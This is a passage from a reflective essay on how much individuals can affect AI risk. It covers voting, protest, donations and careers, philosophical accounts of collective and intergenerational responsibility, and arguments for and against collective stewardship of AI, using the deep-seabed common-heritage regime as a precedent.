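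Experiments on protest are harder to run because nobody can assign marches at random, but rain comes close by keeping people at home in some places and not others. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) studies the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009. It compares rainy places with places that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry, which separates the effect of a large rally from the effect of the local anger that produces one. Dry places had bigger rallies, a stronger movement afterward, and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one extra vote.

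By that measure, spending an afternoon at a rally can have more effect than voting. But the Tea Party rallies launched a movement that had wealthy groups and a television network promoting it and a political party ready to adopt its demands. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the study contains fewer independent comparisons than the number of rallies suggests. Nobody has measured whether a small march about AI has a similar effect.

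### People in rare positions

A few people have had far more influence than any voter or marcher. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

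Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and the country's leaders would have had to fire because of it, probably before radar had confirmed anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that another officer would have reported a real attack half the time, the leaders would then have fired 1 time in 100, and the war would have killed 500 million people. Petrov's decision would then have saved 2.5 million lives in expectation. If the leaders would have fired only 1 time in 10,000, it would have saved 25,000. Both figures are far larger than any in the voting example, and both depend on how Soviet leaders would have responded to a warning they were never asked to act on.

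Petrov could not have foreseen the alarm, and by some accounts he was filling in for a colleague. Someone who joined the early-warning service to prevent a war would almost certainly have retired without facing such an alarm. Still, an officer can prepare for a false alarm without knowing when it will come, and those who staff a warning center can favor people who question their instruments. People who monitor AI models during training, or who decide whether to report a strange result, may be in a similar position.

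A legislator can seek influence more deliberately. American state legislatures have about 7,400 members, and three of them led the writing of the existing AI safety laws. That small share understates the odds for a legislator who tries, because most of the other members never did. Scott Wiener tried twice in California, first with SB 1047 and then with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and his veto mattered more than any legislator's vote. SB 53 became law, but if Wiener had declined to take it on, the advocacy groups behind it would probably have looked for another legislator. Part of his contribution may therefore have been to get the law passed a year or two earlier.

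Positions that are easy to attain usually carry little influence. Even if Michael Swartz had won the vote in Harwood, North Dakota, the result would have bound only one town. Randall Forsberg, whose proposal started the nuclear freeze campaign, is a rare exception, and many people must have written proposals that year that nobody remembers. The famous cases therefore show that one person can have a large effect, but not how much effect someone who tries should expect to have.

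### Donations and careers

Donors can choose between measured and unmeasured benefits. GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life saved rests partly on randomized trials that compared child deaths with and without measures such as insecticide-treated bed nets. No such trial exists for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent. They assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such cases, lowering the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. They considered these figures cautious. They then multiplied the reduction in risk by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. On their main estimate, every $100 spent did as much good as saving a trillion lives.

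The estimated benefit is much smaller if one counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each, which is more than GiveWell's charities need to save a life. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the cost falls to about $240 a life. The recommendation therefore depends on how one counts future people and on the size of the risk. It also depends on the assumption that the money prevents 1 percent of catastrophes, and there is hardly any evidence for that figure.

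Donations can also do harm. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, partly to gain a seat on its board and influence its approach to safety. OpenAI went on to start much of the race that worries safety advocates. The grant may have made the company more careful, helped it grow, or done some of both, and people still dispute whether its overall effect was good or bad. Political donations are easier to trace but can easily fail, as Public First's spending on Bores did.

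Estimates for careers usually begin with the size of the field. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. If those 400 people together reduced that chance from 10 percent to 9 (another invented number), each would account for an average of 0.0025 percentage points, equivalent to about 205,000 of the people now alive.

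A newcomer should expect to contribute less than the average. The people already in the field have probably taken the most promising problems, and an employer that rejects one applicant hires another. If the next candidate would have done the job 90 percent as well, the newcomer's contribution falls from 205,000 lives to 20,500. Over a career of 80,000 hours (the figure that gives the organization its name), that is about a quarter of a life per hour, almost exactly the value of the vote. The match is a coincidence, because the career's contribution would be only 205 lives if the 400 people had reduced the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a full point.

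It can also be unclear whether a career in AI safety will do more good than harm. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, partly as a step toward keeping AI under human control. The same method made chatbots useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success then drew more money into AI development. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that the work did more good than harm because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. His argument depends on a guess about what would have happened without the research, and a person choosing a career today has to make a similar guess before starting.

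## Responsibility for outcomes that are distant and shared

A single vote, subscription or donation almost never decides how AI turns out, but millions of them together pay for the technology and choose the people who regulate it. If the result were a disaster, nearly everyone involved could truthfully say it would have happened without them. Perhaps nobody would be responsible, or people can be responsible for harm their own acts did not change. People may also underestimate the difference they make.

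### When no single act seems to matter

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

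Parfit thought these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they did before, for either of two possible reasons. Pain might get worse by amounts too small to notice, so that each torturer still inflicts a great deal of suffering, spread over a thousand people. Or each torturer might act wrongly by knowingly joining a group that together causes the suffering. Parfit preferred to rely on the second explanation because many people deny that anyone can suffer an unnoticeable pain. In another case, the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and only one torturer turns up and presses the button once. This torturer does what each of the others did but belongs to no group. Parfit was inclined to call the act wrong, though he knew many people who disagreed.

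Judging people by what they do together also answers a moral version of the race argument. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died. Parfit held that both still acted wrongly, because the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. Similarly, if two developers release equally dangerous systems in the same month, neither can excuse itself by saying that the other's system would have done the same harm.

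Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that moral reasoning never needs to appeal to what a group does together. It can appeal instead to the effects of each person's own act, including small chances of large effects, which he had already warned people not to ignore.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) built a general defense on such chances. He imagined a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th prompts him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the total, so the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken. More generally, if *n* people act and one unknown act triggers a harm of size *B*, the expected harm from each act is *B*/*n*.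 Kagan thought even the torture machine works this way, because at some point between no pain and agony, one more switch must change how the victim feels.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a frontier developer's chatbot and correctly believes that the developer's race to build better models endangers everyone. The developer adds computing in blocks that each serve 100,000 subscribers. If the subscriber has no idea how close the developer is to needing another block, canceling has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. The expected reduction is one subscriber's worth of computing, as Kagan would predict.

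In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often know more than this. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. Buying one shirt has almost no expected effect on how many he prints. Real supply chains have similar slack, since some meat goes out of date on the shelf and a power company cannot detect one household switching off its lights. If the chatbot user knows that the developer has plenty of spare computing, the chance that canceling prevents a new block might be only 1 in 100 million. The expected effect is then a thousandth of a subscriber's worth.

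Budolfson also argues that a shopper's money may never reach the factory farm, because the same slack absorbs it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, since the user pays the developer directly. If a tenth of the $240 a year goes into training new models, the user contributes $24. But an extra $24 may not change a training budget in the billions, particularly if investors set that budget, so the threshold problem applies here too. Outsiders seldom know enough about a developer's plans to tell whether Kagan's average or Budolfson's near-zero figure is closer to the truth.

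Julia Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, rejects Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act can help only if it might make the difference. She borrows another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man at most one more drop, which he would not notice. Nefsky thinks adding a pint can still help. She noted in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that many people already see their vote this way, as progress toward a win, without supposing it will decide the election.

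Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's conditions for an act to help bring about an outcome. When someone acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act that way, and possible that it will occur partly because enough do. If a machine is certain to fill the cart anyway, adding another pint does not help. Canceling the chatbot therefore helps only if a boycott could grow large enough to change the developer's conduct but could also fall short. It does not help if investors would cover any lost revenue.

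Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the tests Nefsky applied to rival accounts. One test is whether the reason to act is strong enough to outweigh minor convenience. A chatbot may save its user an hour a day, and the user can't tell from the two conditions alone whether helping a possible boycott is worth losing that hour.

### Taking part, being connected and holding office

Christopher Kutz argues that people can be responsible for a harm they took part in even if their own part made no difference. On the common-sense view, as Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people are accountable only for harms they affected and could control, but members of a large group can often say that they neither affected the harm nor could control it. Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's absence would not have saved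 the city. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his 2000 book *Complicity*, he holds every bomber accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part.

Kutz defines a participant as someone who intends to do their part in a joint project. An engineer who trains a frontier model clearly fits this definition, but a customer who wants help with a cover letter usually doesn't, even if they know what their money funds. Kutz's argument therefore applies much more strongly to employees than to users, although a user who subscribes to support the developer would be closer to the engineer.

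Nefsky objects that it is hard to see how making a contribution counts as doing one's part in a project if the contribution is useless to it. If taking part only means expressing support, a person with a pint of water could keep it and hold up a banner instead. Kutz's account would then give no particular reason to pour the water into the cart or, by the same logic, to cancel the subscription.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that social processes connecting people create obligations of justice, even across national borders. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) traces the idea to campaigns against sweatshops, whose supporters felt responsible for distant garment workers although they did nothing wrong by buying clothes. On this model, people who take part in an unjust process share a forward-looking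 responsibility to join others in changing it, which does not imply blame. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

The chatbot user has little power over the developer but some privilege, if the service gives them an advantage that others cannot afford. They may also belong to a union or professional association that could pressure the developer. Under Young's model, they could keep the subscription but would have a responsibility to work with others for something like outside audits. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. For example, a wealthy retiree who has never used AI could do far more about it than a student who uses it daily, yet Young's model may assign responsibility only to the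 student.

So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who should answer for it, and no one may end up doing so. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Blaming only the person at the top excuses subordinates who knew what was wrong, and blaming the whole organization lets everyone off lightly. Thompson instead judged officials by their own contributions, allowing for ignorance or compulsion that was not their fault. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. In later work he urged organizations to decide in advance who must watch for particular failures.

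A dangerous AI model might reach the public even though a tester reported a problem, because a manager discounted the report, an executive refused to move the launch date and a regulator never asked about problems. Thompson's approach would be to examine what each of them knew and could have done. It gives little reason to blame the user, who never saw the test results and had no part in the release.

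The accounts disagree most about what the user could do instead of canceling.

| Account | Cancel quietly | Keep paying and donate the same sum to AI safety | Keep paying and campaign for outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan | Right if the expected harm of paying exceeds the benefit | Better than canceling if it does more expected good | Better than canceling if it does more expected good |
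| Nefsky | Helps if a successful boycott is possible | May help, but not toward a boycott | Helps if the campaign's success could depend on numbers |
| Kutz | Matters mainly if the user meant to support the developer | Does not undo intentional participation | Does not undo intentional participation |
| Young | Not enough alone | Counts if it supports joint action | Closest to what the model asks |
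| Thompson | Of little relevance | Of little relevance | Useful if audits make particular people answerable |

They disagree much less about a chief executive who knowingly approves a reckless release. That executive probably makes a difference, certainly takes part, has far more power than any customer and holds the office that made the decision.

### Effects on people not yet born

Engineers, customers and executives may also affect people who will live centuries from now. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that an ethics designed for neighbors and contemporaries was no longer adequate for modern technology. He proposed that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He modeled this responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn, who can offer nothing in return.

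Because long-range forecasts are unreliable, Jonas thought that when humanity's survival is at stake, a credible forecast of disaster should count for more than an equally credible forecast of benefit. He held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence to gain an improvement it could live without, though people may gamble with what is theirs. Suppose an AI system had a 90 percent chance of greatly speeding up medical research and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Jonas would refuse the bet, whereas someone who maximizes expected value would weigh the possible benefit against the risk.

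Critics say such a rule would block beneficial technology, since someone can nearly always imagine a disaster. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. Jonas has a partial answer, since his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole and would not have stopped ordinary medicines. But AI might help prevent an engineered pandemic, in which case people could forecast catastrophe both from building it and from refusing to build it. The rule doesn't settle which forecast to follow. It still supports a duty to investigate such forecasts before acting, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something irreversible.

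James Lenman raised a deeper doubt in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts slightly change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so their foreseeable effects may be only a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that morality cannot rest on total consequences. In his view, people still have duties to be honest and kind and to avoid foreseeable harm, but not because these acts make the whole future better.

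Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and nobody has reason to think either more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves saw a more serious problem in what she called complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

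It is often unclear whether an AI policy will do more good than harm. A law that slows American developers might give them time to take precautions, or it might let less careful rivals take the lead. If the law could do as much harm as good, and reasonable estimates of the chance that it helps range from 40 to 60 percent, neither supporting nor opposing it is clearly right. People deciding whether to support it still have reason to look for evidence that would narrow that range, and to favor policies that could be reversed later.

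Christian Tarsney included this kind of unpredictability in a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose an act has probability *p* of putting the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives a particular danger. Later events may erase the difference. Another catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway, or, if the better state were something milder than survival, the world might have reached it without help. If such events arrive at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the difference lasts *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). If it is worth *v* for each year it lasts, its expected value is:

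expected value = *p* × *v*/*r*

At a rate *r* of 1 percent a year, success is worth 100 years of *v*, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 1,000. Later effects count for less because they are less likely to survive, not because later people matter less. Tarsney also considered a civilization that spreads through space, whose value grows with roughly the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so reducing the rate tenfold makes success 10,000 times as valuable.

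Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging over different guesses gives the lowest ones enormous influence. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that *r* is 1 percent and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 0.001 percent. With constant *v*, the average value of success is:

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099 years of *v*

About 91 percent of that total comes from a guess that is 99 percent likely to be wrong. Tarsney concluded that the case for trying to improve the far future may survive the challenge but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. His model supports acting now mainly against extinction and lock-in, whose effects could last. A disclosure law that Congress overrides in ten years would have to be justified by its effects during those ten years.

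### Tiny chances and unlimited demands

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that an extremely small chance of a vast enough benefit is better than a moderate benefit that is guaranteed. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small Pascal thinks the chance is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for it. If Pascal maximizes expected value, he should hand over the wallet.

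Ignoring every chance below some cutoff would solve Pascal's problem, but it would be dangerous in other cases. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any risk of one in a million or less. If there were 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components that had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) makes the cutoff harder to defend. Suppose someone can trade a guaranteed benefit for a 99 percent chance of one ten times as large, then keep making similar trades. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 540 million. To avoid fanaticism, a person must reject one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

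Most work on AI risk is not fanatical in this sense. Amodei puts the chance that AI will go very badly at one in four, which may be wrong but is not tiny. One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be tiny, as with a vote, but many people acting together could have a substantial chance. The objection is stronger when nearly all of an act's value comes from an improbable future with trillions of people, as in some calculations that use Tarsney's model.

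Even without fanaticism, high stakes can demand a great deal of each person. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that spending money on luxuries instead of famine relief is like letting a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid muddying one's clothes. Lichtenberg (2010) notes that Singer has since weakened his proposals considerably. In *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024) argue that some replies may refute Singer's general principles without answering the analogy.

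Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own interests extra weight. If the far future counts in full, this does little to reduce what they must give up. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives, so a donor who valued their own life as much as a billion other lives would still have to give the money.

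Liam Murphy set a firmer limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing that nobody must sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. If adequate AI safety work cost $10 billion a year and a billion people could afford to contribute equally, each would owe $10. Most of them would pay nothing, but under Murphy's limit the rest would still owe only $10. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults nearby walks away, most people think the other should save both, which is more than Murphy's limit requires. A tax could collect the $10 from everyone, but only in countries whose governments agreed to impose it.

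## Arguments for and against collective stewardship of AI

Dividing the burden of AI safety fairly would require an institution that could bind everyone. Collective stewardship is a broader version of this idea, in which humanity, or its institutions together, would hold advanced AI in trust for everyone it affects, including people not yet born. People can share a technology in several ways, and the four main arguments for stewardship don't all support the same one.

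### What people could share

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people mean by "democratizing" AI: sharing its use, its development, its profits, and its governance, meaning influence over decisions about the other three.

These goals can conflict. For example, *Democratising AI* describes a tool that people could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons, and suggests releasing such tools in stages. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) lets others use the model and develop it further, but nobody can recall it afterward, so later voters have less to decide. Seger and colleagues give governance the main role because somebody has to settle such conflicts.

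Researchers often use "democratize" more loosely. According to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), in papers that claim to democratize a technology, the word mostly means wider access and use, and 75 percent of these papers don't state a goal. A company can democratize AI in this sense by offering a free chatbot, without giving anyone a say in what the company trains next.

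### Four arguments for stewardship

The all-affected principle, as Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, put it, is that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. The argument for AI is short:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. Decisions about advanced AI could affect everyone's interests.
3. Everyone should therefore have a say in those decisions.

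In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out a problem with the first premise. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the release of a dangerous model. Allowing it would affect the whole world, while refusing would mostly affect the developer and its customers. Nobody can tell whom the decision affects until it is made, and the result may depend on who was allowed to vote. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

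*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries between groups of voters, which was its original purpose. One possible fix is to give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss this idea in *The All Affected Principle*, along with Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among decisions as they like. For example, someone with 100 points could put 90 toward decisions about AI and almost none toward fishing quotas.

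The difficulty of deciding who is affected matters less for decisions that might cause extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. It matters more for ordinary decisions, such as how much to charge for a chatbot.

Another argument for collective stewardship is that companies that profit from a commons owe something back to it. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, note that developers train models on writing, code and images that millions of people made public. They conclude that developers should contribute good data, help pay for outside monitoring and, in some cases, share ownership.

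One can conclude that AI itself belongs to everyone only by also assuming that whatever people build from shared knowledge is shared property. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly came close to this assumption in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), arguing that most modern wealth comes from inherited knowledge and that society may claim much of that wealth. But their argument applies to nearly every invention, so it is a better argument for taxing wealth in general than for treating AI differently.

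The common-knowledge argument therefore mostly supports sharing profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. In its illustrative schedule, a company would give away 1 percent of the profits that fall between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of those that fall between 1 and 10 percent. If world output were $110 trillion and a company made $2.2 trillion in profit, it would owe about $230 billion, or $28 per person alive.

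Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people owe something to the whole line of generations. He borrows Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past generations left people alive today a civilization they did not build.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential, and future people can do nothing to prevent it.
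3. People alive today therefore hold that potential in trust and must protect it.

Like Jonas, Ord grounds a duty in the helplessness of those who depend on it. But this duty doesn't settle who should act as trustee. A company could claim the role and argue that its lead over careless rivals protects the future. A court can ordinarily remove a trustee who harms the beneficiaries, but unborn people cannot sue. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot overrule them.

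Letting everyone alive vote would not solve the problem either. A majority of living people, especially the old and the ill, might risk extinction for faster medical research, a bet Jonas would refuse, even though unborn people would lose the most if it went wrong. Trusteeship therefore supports limits on present majorities as well as on companies.

The remaining argument concerns consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right against other people exposing them to danger, though good reasons can override it. Applied to AI:

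1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people unless they consent or belong to a fair arrangement that justifies it.
2. Frontier developers may be imposing a risk of catastrophe on everyone.
3. Most people have not consented, and no such arrangement exists.
4. Developers therefore may not continue on their own authority.

Hansson allowed an exception for fair arrangements because a right not to be put at risk by others would otherwise forbid driving. Drivers endanger one another, but the system as a whole benefits each of them. AI doesn't yet fit this exception. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as an investor in California but can expect much less of the profit. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. Sharing AI's benefits widely could make the risk easier to justify but would not reduce it.

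I think the argument from consent is the most persuasive of the four because it requires no view about who owns knowledge or how much future people count. But it assumes that AI might cause a catastrophe, which some experts deny. It would limit governments as well as companies, since a license from the American government could at most give Americans' consent.

### The deep seabed as common heritage

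Governments have tried before to hold a valuable resource in common for everyone. On November 1, 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned a UN committee that countries with the right technology would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) shows that Pardo wanted governments to consider international control "before events take an irreversible course", though an American congressman had already asked, "why the rush?"

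Pardo thought the metal on the seabed was worth a fortune. Potato-sized lumps of ore called nodules cover much of the Pacific floor. Pardo cited estimates that they held enough copper for 6,000 years at the world's 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mining and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50, and the metal in it would sell for $40 to $100.

The General Assembly passed a moratorium on seabed mining in 1969. The next year it declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" (Goldie, 2024, *The Common Heritage Of Mankind*). The phrase came to mean that nobody could own the area, that humanity would manage it and share the benefits, and that countries would use it peacefully and conserve it for later generations.

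The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into an institution. It set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining and a company called the Enterprise to mine on humanity's behalf. Private miners would have to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries held back from ratifying.

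Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to bring them in. The General Assembly adopted the new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The agreement kept the words "common heritage" but ended mandatory technology transfer and all production controls, according to UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment*. It also required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures, according to the environmental law database Ecolex. The United States has still not ratified the convention or the agreement.

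The arrangement now faces its most serious challenge. The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and its council [delayed them again] in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

The Trump administration is meanwhile offering permits under a 1980 American law. In January it let companies apply for exploration and mining at the same time, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The subsidiary wants to mine 65,000 square kilometers of the international seabed. Its sister companies hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of that area.

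The Metals Company expects a US decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That may be optimistic, since an official quoted in van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* promised only a first mining permit within 12 months. Conservation groups have sued over an earlier step in the process, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

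In November the United States also leased more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for exploration. Those are American waters, so they were never part of the common heritage. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) notes that nobody has yet begun commercial deep-sea mining.

The Authority has therefore had no mining profits to share in the 59 years since Pardo's speech. Its rules may have discouraged some companies, but the expense of deep-sea mining probably did too. The common heritage principle has lasted through decades when breaking it would have earned little, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it can last once mining is profitable.

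AI would be harder to hold in common than the seabed. The seabed lay outside every country and nobody was using it, whereas companies already own the leading models and run them inside national borders. Industrial countries won weaker seabed rules just by staying out, and the United States and China could do the same with AI. But they might have more reason to cooperate over AI, because an uncontrolled system could harm the country that built it.

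### Objections to public control

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, and that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also take time and money, which can itself be unfair, and participants might overlook moral problems outside their own concerns. He also doubts that participation would fix the injustices that prompt calls for it.

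These objections are convincing for something like a spam filter but weaker for frontier models. Frontier developers may be endangering people who have no vote in the developer's country, and no existing international institution can stop them. Himmelreich would also rather make government agencies more democratic than ask the public to join in every decision. He isn't defending private control, and stewardship through an accountable regulator would fit his view.

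In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight skeptical arguments they consider misconceptions. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer milestones for judging how democratic an organization's decisions about AI have become. These milestones could help people recognize when a company consults the public and then ignores the answers.

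Voters' lack of expertise is a more general worry. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem showing that a large vote magnifies voters' knowledge or ignorance. If 1,001 people each have an independent 51 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time, but that falls to about 26 percent if each person's chance is 49 percent. Real voters share news sources and make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their judgments were independent.

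One reply is Kris Rose's suggestion that the public choose values in assemblies and leave the technical work to experts. An article on the German site Publix likewise argues that technical expertise is not enough. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to escape control, but not how much risk the nurse should accept.

Stewardship may also be too slow. The law of the sea convention came 15 years after Pardo's speech and took effect 12 years after that. But creating an institution usually takes much longer than using it, especially if it has emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act.

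A steward with enough power to stop every developer might also become a tyrant. It could seize the most capable AI for itself, or a majority could use the steward to impose its beliefs on everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley criticizes a kind of democracy that tries to discover the majority's true values and push minorities into going along with them. A narrow mandate would reduce this danger, because an agency that could only stop dangerous training would have less control over people's beliefs than one that wrote the rules for every chatbot. But the mandate would restrain the agency only as long as somebody else was strong enough to enforce it.

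### The case for dispersed control

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people can manage shared resources without a single owner or a central government. Swiss villagers had shared alpine pastures for centuries, and Spanish farmers had shared irrigation canals. The successful groups usually had clear membership, rules that users helped write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that grew with repeated offenses. Ostrom later recommended that many overlapping bodies make decisions about climate change, so that cities and countries could act without waiting for a global treaty.

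AI regulation in the United States already looks a little like this. Illinois can try audits, and other states can copy them if they work. But Ostrom's villagers could watch their neighbors and recover from a bad year. With AI, outsiders can't easily see what a developer is training, and one careless center could harm all the others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people speed up technologies that favor defense over attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to hack. If people can defend themselves easily, they don't need a powerful central authority to protect them.

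An invented example shows how much depends on defense. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing an accident, a single steward with the same chance would be safer as long as its chance of becoming a tyranny stayed below about 17 percent, counting tyranny as equally bad. If defenses contained nine out of ten of the developers' accidents, their combined risk of an uncontained accident would fall to about 2 percent. A single steward without such defenses would then have no advantage, even if it could never become a tyranny.

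Nobody knows whether defenses against advanced AI will be that good, and Buterin doesn't rely on them entirely. In 2025 he suggested a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down their rivals' chips and keep their own running.

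### The UN's panel and dialogue

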